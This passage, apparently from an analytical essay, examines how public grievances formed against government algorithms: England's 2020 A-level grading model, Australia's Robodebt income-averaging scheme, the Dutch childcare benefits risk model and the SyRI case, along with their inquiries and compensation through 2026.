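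Early on, users most often blamed the algorithm, but later they increasingly blamed Ofqual and ministers. Johnson's "mutant" remark does not seem to have helped him. The tweet that drew the most engagement that day asked "who set the parameters for ofqual's algorithm? ministers!" and went on to ask who should resign. An earlier analysis of the same tweets, using software that scores emotion, found a sharp drop in mood that day, but part of the drop may only reflect the software counting "mutant" as a negative word.

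Heaton and colleagues searched only for tweets containing phrases such as "Ofqual algorithm" and "A level algorithm", so their study cannot show that the public blamed the algorithm more than the government. A tweet that said only "Williamson must go" would be missing from the data. The study can show how people who had already named the algorithm divided up the blame, and even they often mentioned the people responsible for it. Of the tweets quoted in the study, the one with by far the most engagement, at 96,471 likes and retweets, attributed the algorithm to Johnson.

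The grammar of a sentence also doesn't reliably show who or what the writer blames. "The storm destroyed the house" makes the storm the actor, but people who say it don't hold the storm morally responsible. Some tweets did condemn the algorithm, including one that called it racist and "downright evil". Others may have made it the subject only because that gave the shortest sentence. Heaton and colleagues do not report how many tweets fell into each group, and they acknowledge that their readings are partly subjective.

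These tweets reveal little about the people in the street. The people who posted them included a parent whose daughter had lost out, at least one university also posted, and we can't tell which of them, if any, joined a demonstration. Engagement figures partly measure how many followers an account has. A survey of the demonstrators, like those Ketelaars analysed, would be much better evidence of why they protested. The tweets do show that the name was circulating widely while the protests were forming, and that anyone who saw one with thousands of likes could tell that thousands of others had seen it too.

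### What students feared before results day

Bhopal and Myers surveyed 583 A-level students between April and August 2020, recruiting mostly through social media and message boards, and interviewed 53 of them by Skype. Their paper reports only the interviews. Thorne (2020) published some of the survey results in a University of Nottingham announcement, *Impact of Covid-19 has created stark discrepancies in students' experiences*, two days before the A-level results came out. The announcement gives the number of interviews as 53, so the interviews seem to have been complete before any student saw a calculated grade.

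Of the survey's respondents, 21% were happy that the government had cancelled exams, 46% would have preferred to sit them and 33% were undecided. Heaton and colleagues misreport the 21% as the share who were happy with their results, which nobody had yet received. Satisfaction with how schools had handled the crisis was 82% among white students, 67% among Black students and 42% among Asian students.

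In the interviews, students mostly worried about their teachers, and 45 of the 53 were aware that teachers' grades might be biased. Several students from ethnic minorities expected their teachers to mark them down, and one described white classmates with weaker records who had received higher predictions. Students at private schools made similar complaints about a system they expected to benefit from. One of them knew of parents who had arranged to see the head teacher because they believed paying fees entitled them to good results.

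A few days later, protesters were calling on the government to accept the teachers' grades. If the interviews are a fair guide, many students had recently seen those grades as the main source of unfairness. Bhopal and Myers point out that the reversal did not address teacher bias and may have disadvantaged some students.

This suggests that the algorithm very quickly became the common target and displaced an older grievance. A student who distrusted one biology teacher could not expect strangers to share that complaint, but everyone with a lowered grade could blame the same model. The evidence is limited, though, because the interviewees had volunteered and may not have been the people who protested. One of the study's stated aims was to examine students' views on whether teachers were objective, so the interviewers had presumably raised the subject. A student can also, without contradiction,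 distrust teachers and still prefer a teacher's grade to a lower one.

### The algorithm, the ministers or the class system

The first two markers of a focal grievance, naming and blaming, are clearly present. People used the word "algorithm" before the results came out, chanted it in the street and described the algorithm as ruining lives. Evidence for the third marker, a demand that someone remove or change the algorithm, is mixed for the street protests but stronger online, where people told the government to make a U-turn and use the teachers' grades. People who objected to the algorithm still had to address this demand to ministers, who had the power to grant it.

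The title of openDemocracy's *The problem isn't the algorithm, it's the class system* offers a rival reading. On this view, the important decision was to protect the qualification's value by tying each school's results to its past performance, and the algorithm only carried out that decision. *The A-level algorithm chaos reveals society's racist, classist biases* (Akec, 2020), written on the day of the reversal, blamed both government mishandling and a flawed algorithm.

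openDemocracy's argument about what caused the harm is persuasive, since a different aim would have produced a different model. It explains less well why people protested when they did. Exam results in England differ by social class every summer without protests in Parliament Square. Statistical control of grades was not new either. In an ordinary year, exam boards generally set grade boundaries so that national results stay close to predictions from students' earlier exams, and few people outside education pay attention.

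In 2020 students had no exam scripts, so the results of earlier students at their school could decide their grades. Meadway thought a method like this was bound to fail because, although it might be right on average, the "average student" does not exist. This is an objection to the model's design, not just a complaint about class. But the model did make class inequality unusually easy to see, because it turned a general pattern into a rule applied to individual students.

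Ofqual and its critics also meant different things by fairness. Ofqual tested, among other things, whether the model would widen the existing gaps between groups, and it found no evidence that its process had introduced bias. Many critics objected that the model reproduced those gaps, which it could do without widening them.

Bhopal and Myers cite evidence that private-school students still did much better in top grades after teachers' grades were restored. If class inequality had been the protesters' main target, one might expect large protests about that gap, but none seem to have followed. This is only a rough test, because students who had just recovered their university places had less to protest about, whatever they thought of the class system. Protests against Williamson did continue, so the minister was probably a target in his own right for some people.

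On balance, the algorithm was a focal grievance and more than a label, because it gave students with different schools, subjects and politics one thing to object to. But they also had a minister within walking distance who could grant what they wanted, and the protest would probably have been much less effective without him.

### Kolkman's "critical audience"

Kolkman took hope from the students, parents, teachers and journalists who scrutinised the model, its data and the appeals process in August 2020, and called them a "critical audience". Experts had spent years working on tools to check and explain algorithms, but Kolkman argued that such work achieves little unless people outside the project pay attention to it. Kolkman wanted similar audiences for other algorithms and wondered whether a regulator could help, but recognised that most systems affect smaller groups who are unlikely to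 attract the media.

There is little sign that this audience kept examining algorithms as a group. It had formed around one set of results, and most of its members got what they wanted within four days. In 2021, teachers set the grades without any adjustment by an algorithm, according to a research brief by the Sutton Trust, an education charity, so that year's students had no model to scrutinise. Benjamin's history of the slogan includes a similar burst of attention in February 2016, when Twitter users took up #FuckTheAlgorithm to protest against a change to the order in which the site displayed posts.

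Specialists continued some of the scrutiny. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) studied the teachers' grades in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, and Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) examined which students the differences between teachers' and calculated grades had affected in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. Researchers at University College London and the LSE asked 300 students whose exams the government had cancelled a similar question. These researchers were studying a model that the government had already abandoned, whereas Kolkman had hoped for people who would catch the next one before it did harm.

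## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Unlike English students, who received their grades on the same morning, Australian welfare recipients received Robodebt's demands separately, over more than four years, and few could tell how many others had received one. A campaign still formed within four months of the scheme's full launch in September 2016, although Chwe's and Granovetter's theories suggest that a common complaint should form slowly in these conditions. The government then took almost three more years to abandon its method of calculating debts.

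### How averaging created debts

Australian law ties many benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses their job gets help when they need it. Employers often told the tax office only what they had paid a person over the financial year, and Robodebt spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. The system averages this over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit. If an income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit to zero, the system calculates that she owes 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, and a 10% penalty brings this to A$7,150, although she actually owes nothing.

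Averaging also understates her income while she had the job, but this doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefit in those months. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have been right. The errors therefore fell on people with irregular work. An Austaxpolicy article by Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report on averaging for the later Royal Commission, singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

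The result could also depend on the dates her employer reported. If the employer had given the exact dates she worked, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over those 13 fortnights and calculated no debt.

This arithmetic doesn't need a computer, and the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, checked each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. After the full launch, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number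 of files it had once reviewed in a year.

### Proving that there was no debt

Officials previously had to find evidence of a debt, but under Robodebt the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it.

Disproving a debt was often difficult. People might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had said they had to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. The department wanted people to respond online because its savings depended on keeping them away from its staff. According to the Commission's overview, employees deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

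If someone didn't respond, the department averaged their income anyway. It had good reason to expect that most people would not reply, because it sometimes wrote to addresses that were years out of date and only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Replying could be just as harmful, because people who logged on and confirmed that the employer's name and the yearly total were correct, as they often were, got no warning that the system would then average that total. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

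The debt notices did not explain the calculation. One person quoted in RealKM's *Giving language to the people* (2019) made five phone calls to find out what a spreadsheet from Centrelink meant. Three staff members could not explain it, and a fourth had never heard of it. Like the refused applicants in Indiana, someone in this position might easily suspect an error in their own records before suspecting one in a national formula.

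### From separate letters to a shared complaint

People who met many recipients were best placed to notice a pattern. Many distressed constituents brought their debt notices to Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament. Wilkie (2023) recalls in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* that he raised the alarm in public, with the Ombudsman and with ministers as early as 2016. Darren O'Donovan, a legal academic, saw students in tears asking for assignment extensions because they had received debt notices. According to *Beyond the fast and the furious* (Coatney, 2025), a study of 500 news articles and videos, O'Donovan later complained that some editors had treated the subject as a "welfare" or "summer" story. Other journalists took it up early, including reporters at *Guardian Australia* and at Hack, a youth programme on the public broadcaster ABC.

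The hashtag #NotMyDebt first trended on Twitter on 26 December 2016. Over the New Year weekend, Lyndsey Jackson, a digital strategist, set up a website of the same name to gather information and people's stories. Jackson told RealKM that the hashtag had provided a "curated focal point", which is close to Schelling's use of the term. Volunteers looked for people complaining on social media and asked them to add their stories. Jackson had thought 20 stories would make an interesting mix, but more than 300 arrived in the first month or so, and the total reached 1,231 by November 2019.

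That is about one story for every 350 people the government raised an unlawful debt against. The collection was far too small and self-selected to measure the harm, but it could still help people coordinate, because anyone who read it could see that strangers had received the same kind of demand, and that other readers could see this too.

Jackson also found the scheme hard to explain. Early news reports did not cover the technical problem because, in Jackson's view, reporters did not yet know how to describe it. Volunteers tested wording on Twitter, then used simpler explanations on Facebook so that people there could explain the scheme to one another. Over time, people with no technical background became comfortable talking about data matching and the reversed burden of proof. In Javeline's terms, the volunteers made a complicated problem look simple.

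The Conversation's *The rise of robodebt* found that about 100 Twitter accounts produced around half the posts in the campaign's first months, while some 10,000 others engaged with them. This resembles the start of one of Granovetter's cascades, except that some of the website's volunteers had no debt of their own and were acting first on behalf of people whom Centrelink could punish more easily. Asher Wolf, one of the campaign's main organisers, recalled in The Canberra Times' *Robodebt was an algorithmic weapon of calculated political cruelty* that its core included hackers, lawyers, data scientists and union members.

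Activists also protested in person early in 2017, occupying the office of Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, and burning debt notices outside a Centrelink office in Redfern, Sydney. But much of the campaign took other forms. Wolf describes volunteers obtaining internal manuals through freedom of information requests and people working backwards from their own debts to find the faulty arithmetic. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about averaging in December 2016, and Labor and Greens politicians criticised the scheme in parliament. Calls about the debts to Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, rose 300%.

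According to RealKM (2019), campaigns involving #NotMyDebt had some early successes, getting tens of thousands of debts recalled from collectors and preventing the scheme's extension to age and disability pensioners. These are the movement's own accounts of its influence, so they may overstate it.

### The name "robodebt"

Officials called the original budget measure "Employment Income Matching" and its online stage the "Online Compliance Intervention". The Conversation credits activists with introducing the name "robodebt" in late 2016, while Wolf credits the journalist Ben Eltham and the university lecturer Belinda Barnet. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since the activists included writers and academics.

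Most of the campaign's early activity used #NotMyDebt, and #Robodebt only gradually took over during 2017. The name "Robodebt" therefore did not start the campaign, since people were already converging on a shared complaint before it became the usual label. This only partly supports the prediction that a short name helps people find a common target, because #NotMyDebt was also short and did not mention a machine.

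The name "Robodebt" probably did more than "Not my debt" to help the complaint last and spread. Senators and journalists who had never received a letter could condemn Robodebt, but "Not my debt" was a claim about the speaker's own account. The name also still fit the scheme whenever the department changed its procedures. By mid-January 2017, a reporter was asking the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, about "robo-letters".

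A column in the Goulburn Post calls the name "Robodebt" a political weapon, but O'Donovan, whom it quotes, used that term for the unpaid volunteers who had built the campaign. His description seems more accurate, because the name probably would not have spread far without the volunteers, who would have had plenty to campaign on under another name.

### The risk of speaking publicly

In January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts from people with obviously wrong debts. The government could have stopped the scheme then, but ministers defended it. Tudge had already warned on television that people who owed money might go to prison. His office now looked for friendlier coverage in newspapers whose readers it expected to resent welfare recipients.

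In February 2017 the *Sydney Morning Herald* published a piece in which Andie Fox, a single mother, wrote that Centrelink had "terrorised" her over a debt. Tudge's office and the department then gave journalists details of her case, some of which appeared in print. Rachelle Miller, the minister's media adviser, told the Royal Commission that releasing the details had been a last resort to regain control of the story. The privacy regulator later found no breach. SBS's *Shut this story down* reports Miller's evidence that journalists had received information from complainants' files after publishing negative stories.

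The Commission found that the release was part of a media strategy to discourage public criticism, and that it had an "observable impact" on people's willingness to speak to the media, according to a passage of its report reproduced by North Coast Voices. Wolf also recalls a backlash, so the release may have frightened people who had not yet spoken but angered those who were already campaigning.

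Chwe's account of publicity helps explain why exposing one person could deter so many. People who read a published complaint learn that others share it, but if the complainant's file is published too, they also learn what may happen to them if they complain. In Granovetter's terms, publishing the file raises their thresholds for complaining. Centrelink could do this because it held records on everyone it paid, whereas Ofqual had no comparable power over the students in Parliament Square.

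### Three years of separate victories

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because the tribunal found that an average could not prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them, and people continued to dispute their debts individually even when the government was losing cases.

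The Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about the government, could have broken the pattern, but officials persuaded him not to question the legality of averaging in his April 2017 report. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. In August 2018 a law firm told the department responsible for welfare policy, in draft advice, that averaging was not permissible. The department neither acted on the advice nor had it finalised.

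Victoria Legal Aid brought two cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, known as *Masterton*, government lawyers warned that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping the case would end before the court ruled on the method. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, then also concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and the government conceded the second case, *Amato*. On 19 November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The court made its declaration in *Amato* shortly afterwards. The concession came three years and two months after the scheme's full launch.

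The lawsuits make it harder to say how much the shared grievance achieved. Unlike a protest, a lawsuit needs only one willing person and a lawyer, and a ruling can then apply to everyone. Two recipients supported by a legal aid office might have ended Robodebt without a hashtag campaign. But the department could easily settle with one person, as the first case showed, and the publicity probably helped bring lawyers another client. Victoria Legal Aid describes its challenge as a contribution to the broader campaign.

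### Refunds, compensation and the officials

On the day of the announcement, recipients began a class action, with Katherine Prygodicz as lead applicant. Centrelink had twice pursued her for more than A$14,000. In May 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel other debts. It settled the class action that November. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, finding that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

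*Accountability and justice*, a report by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, had recommended a Royal Commission, and Labor set one up after winning the 2022 election. The Commission heard 115 witnesses, received 1,099 submissions and reported on 7 July 2023 with 57 recommendations. It found that government lawyers had raised doubts in 2014 about averaging, and that the proposal put to cabinet had falsely said the scheme would not change how officials assessed income. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

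This evidence allowed the recipients' lawyers to reopen the class action. The first settlement had distributed about A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment would be about A$3,800 if they all qualify. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

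In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported in June 2024 that the NACC had declined to investigate because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025, after a former High Court judge reconsidered that decision.

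The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet submission, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and the other three. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. The government published the sealed chapter the same week and said that all the investigations had ended. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising" (Canberra Daily, *Revealed*, 2026).

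### A machine's name and a government's decisions

Robodebt meets the markers of naming and demanding more clearly than the exam protests do. Opponents wanted the government to stop using the system, and even the Royal Commission adopted their name for it. The *Amato* declaration was about the method itself. The marker of blame is less clear, because people used "robodebt" for the whole scheme, including the decisions of the ministers and officials who ran it.

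The name "Robodebt" is somewhat misleading. Staff handled the cases in a version the department ran in 2015, which still relied on the tax figure when people did not respond. When the online system later failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers, and the debts continued. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand. Automation let the department do it hundreds of thousands of times, which is why so many people had the same complaint at once.

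There is little sign that the name "Robodebt" led people to see the scandal as a computer fault and overlook those who had approved the scheme. The Conversation's researchers found that by late 2018 Twitter users increasingly linked #Robodebt to the governing Liberal/National Coalition, and that many pro-Labor accounts joined in from 2019. The headline of Wolf's article calls the scheme an "algorithmic weapon", but Wolf blames the government throughout. The courts also moved towards blaming the government. Murphy leaned towards seeing the scheme as a blunder in 2021, but the summary of Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, lists "ministerial incompetence" and misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

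Ministers insisted for years that the system was working and that nothing important had changed. They did not try to blame the machine, as Boris Johnson did with his "mutant algorithm". The word "robodebt" was a useful accusation against their defence because it drew attention to the human checks that the department had removed. Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Morrison blamed departmental officials when he responded to the findings in 2026.

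Concluding that such names never divert blame would be risky. Labor had an obvious interest in tying the scandal to its opponents, and it won the power to hold an inquiry. If both major parties had supported Robodebt, or a private company had run it, people who used the name might have found it much harder to get the decisions behind the scheme investigated.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) gave automation less attention than the scheme's name might suggest. Two of its 57 recommendations deal mainly with automated decisions in general, and another two with data matching. Most of the rest concern matters such as legal advice, the treatment of recipients and the conduct of public servants. The government accepted 49 of the 57 in full. Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt*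 (2023) that this would prevent another Robodebt. But in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

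## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch call this scandal the *toeslagenaffaire*, or benefits affair, a name that, unlike "Robodebt", does not refer to a machine. Parents spent years fighting the tax authority over childcare benefits it had stopped or reclaimed, and few if any knew that it used software to score applications for risk. Many later accounts, especially in English, nevertheless centre on an algorithm. The algorithm may have become the grievance only in hindsight, and mainly among people it had never affected. Testing that idea requires separating the effects of the software from those of the law and of officials' decisions.

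### What the risk model did

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks afterwards. In 2013 its benefits department began using a "risk classification model" to select applications for staff to check before payment. The most detailed account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), for which the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, inspected the department's systems and obtained eight of the model's scorecards.

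The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Every application got a score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more it resembled the incorrect examples. Each month the department scored all the applications and sent the 100 with the highest scores to staff, who could delay payment while they asked for documents. Staff could not see which indicators had produced the score.

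One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. On the scorecard for May 2018, the possible answers were worth 8 points and minus 1. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The surviving documents show that the model used this indicator from March 2016 until October 2018, when the department dropped it because it no longer helped predict errors. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

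Other sources give software a larger role. A case summary from the University of Antwerp describes two algorithms, one that found minor errors in parents' paperwork and automatically stopped their benefits, and another that selected people for audits. According to the summary, parents flagged as potential fraudsters lost their benefits without any review by an official. But ministers told parliament that staff always made the decisions about entitlement, and that even a high score did not always lead to a check. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted people with a second nationality. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model treated anyone with Dutch citizenship simply as Dutch. The confusion may have arisen because the department's fraud investigators did look up second nationalities, but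 in separate database searches.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is the better source on the model's inputs because it saw the scorecards. Its account of how staff handled the selected files relies more on the tax authority's statements, which had been wrong before. The sources agree that the model dates from about 2013, that citizenship affected the score, and that parents could lose payments before anyone had shown they had done anything wrong.

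The model ran from April 2013 until July 2020, or about 87 months. At the quota of 100 files a month, it would have sent staff about 8,700 applications, which gives a rough estimate of how many people it could have harmed. The government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The true number of files may have been higher, since the department also said that it checked, in principle, everything scoring above 0.8. But unless the number was several times higher, most of these parents must have come to the authority's attention in some other way.

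### How small errors became large debts

Some parents also came under investigation through a fraud team set up in 2013. A criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. The team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare agencies and the parents who used them. It worked from tips, including some from the police and local health services. According to the tax authority, the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores but did not use the model to choose its cases.

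Officials discriminated in this case without needing a model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Once officials had opened a file, they could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the costs. For example, if a low-income family's childcare cost €15,000 a year, the state covered 96%, or €14,400, and the parents owed €600. If they paid only €500, a proportionate correction would have been €96, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would have had to repay the full €14,400. A high-income family with the same bill would have had to repay €5,000, because the benefit covered only a third of its costs.

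If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, the authority by default also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether this was true, and those parents could not repay in instalments. The authority had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

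The model made the department more likely to pick parents without Dutch citizenship, which was a serious wrong in itself. But if the department had picked its 100 files a month by lottery, the parents it picked would have faced the same rule and the same debts.

### What the parents knew

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International found that the tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions or say which documents were missing. Staff could not have told parents why the model had selected them, because they did not have that information.

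The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also struggled to establish the facts. In April 2017 it received a tip that the department was recording second nationalities and appeared to be checking non-Dutch applicants more often. The tax authority replied that July that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but its benefits director admitted in April 2019 that the reply had not been entirely accurate. The National Ombudsman began investigating the department's risk profiles in February 2018 but dropped the investigation that December.

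Shame probably kept some people from discussing their experiences with each other. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), by the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, quotes a person who was wrongly labelled a fraudster and felt ashamed: "Most people around me didn't know this, and still don't."

Parents who used the same childcare agency were more likely to find one another. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to hundreds of clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took on many of their cases and could see that the same thing had happened to all of them. In August 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 of these families. Starting in 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws turned the affair into a national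 scandal.

These families were among the fraud team's cases. If the tax authority's account is right, the model had not selected the parents who did most to expose the scandal. Some parents were picked by an algorithm without knowing it, but many others were not picked by one at all, so it is misleading to say that the parents simply did not know.

The public learned about the discrimination before it learned much about the model. On 11 May 2020 *Trouw* reported in a headline that there had been ethnic profiling at the tax authority after all. The headline, which the finance ministry cited in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020), did not mention an algorithm. The government's audit service had already reported that the model used nationality, but the first detailed public description came from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in July 2020, the month the department stopped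 using the model.

### Two inquiries and a resignation

Also in July 2020, parliament appointed a committee to investigate the scandal. Its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

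A second committee then investigated how the scandal could have happened. After 40 public hearings, it published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. The committee held all three branches of government responsible. The cabinet had drafted bad laws, and parliament had passed them and failed to fix them. Officials had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people although they knew how devastating the results were. The committee also blamed budget cuts and criticised MPs and journalists for pushing for a tougher line on fraud.

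According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was "blind to the people"*, the committee also found that risk models had singled out single mothers and ethnically diverse parents, and that this "was no coincidence". But only two of its 19 recommendations mainly concern data and digital tools. One is for more knowledge of their risks and safeguards against them, and the other is for a bigger budget for the data protection authority. The rest deal with matters such as the benefits law, legal aid and the courts.

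### Compensation in 2026

By February 2026 the government had assessed every parent it recognised as a victim, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). About 69,000 people had applied, and the more than 43,000 it accepted each received at least €30,000. About 7,400 were contesting their assessments. The average payment was over €40,000, but only 3,300 of the some 19,000 parents who had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, had received compensation for them by March (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026).

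Progress since then has been slow. The foundation that handles most of the claims for further losses completes about 300 a month but would need to complete 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, Hart van Nederland reported in September (*Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*). In October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

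NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, whose sources say that 20,000 or more of the parents who received compensation were not victims. The government had accepted many parents as victims because it assumed the authority had stopped their benefits without first sending a warning letter, but its own records showed that many had received one. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. If *NRC*'s sources are right, there were at most about 24,000 real victims, close to Bouwmeester's estimate of 26,000. The model's 8,700 files would then account for a larger share of the victims, but still a minority, even if every file had led to a wrongful demand.

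### SyRI, an algorithm that campaigners did attack

While the benefits scandal was unfolding, Dutch campaigners did target an algorithm. A coalition of civil rights groups, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers sued the state over SyRI (System Risk Indication). Public bodies used SyRI to combine their data on people's work, benefits and taxes, and to flag people who seemed likely to be committing fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that these bodies used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households.

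In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private and family life. The court struck down the legislation behind the system, and the government stopped using SyRI. This campaign has all the markers of a grievance against an algorithm, because the claimants named SyRI, held it responsible for violating people's rights and demanded an end to it.

The case against SyRI concerned privacy and the harm that such a system could do, and the court likewise referred to a "risk" of bias. The claimants were not a crowd of people whom SyRI had ruined. In Amoore's terms, the case was closer to the older privacy campaigns than to the exam protests. Like the court challenges to Robodebt, it did not depend on a crowd.

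SyRI was much easier to attack than the childcare model. It had an official name and its own legislation, so campaigners could find out about it and challenge its legal basis. The childcare model was an internal tool for sorting files. Parents could not have organised against it while the tax authority was telling even the regulator that it did not select people by nationality.

OpenGlobalRights argues that both victories "ring hollow". The same parties and the same prime minister stayed in power after the cabinet resigned. They were also preparing a law, nicknamed "Super-SyRI", that would let public agencies and private parties analyse even larger pools of data together. OpenGlobalRights argues that the root cause was a political climate that treated poor people and immigrants as suspects, and that stopping one system at a time would not change it.

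Later events mostly support this. The Senate approved "Super-SyRI" in 2024. The same year, the second parliamentary committee warned that the underlying patterns remained and that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow". *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, a study of risk selection by government bodies, describes continuing doubt about whether the tax and benefits services' automated tools need a specific legal basis. In September 2026, more than 4,000 people were still waiting for help from their municipalities, and the interior minister confirmed that a new discrimination test for government organisations would remain voluntary (IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*).

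"Hollow" still seems too strong. The court ended SyRI, and the parents won refunds and compensation they would not otherwise have had. OpenGlobalRights itself counts the government's promises of a mandatory register of algorithms and human rights assessments as important wins. But the SyRI case suggests a weakness in targeting one named system, because the government can give up that system and pursue the same policy under another name.

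### Hindsight and distance

Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* in October 2021, nine months after the cabinet resigned. It called the risk model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal, and said it did not blame all the harm on the discrimination it described. Amnesty would hardly have called the algorithm underreported if it had been the main grievance all along.

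The report's title was less cautious than its text, and its demands were mostly about algorithms. Amnesty called on the government to stop using opaque systems to detect social security fraud and to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions with serious consequences. The government objected that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably answered that a model that scores people on whether they are Dutch scores them on nationality, even if it ignores which other nationality they have.

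In response to the report, the MP Renske Leijten asked the government that same month to publish the model. The ministry explained the model in two letters before the end of the year. It followed them with *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which analysed the model's results and also covered its use for rent benefit.

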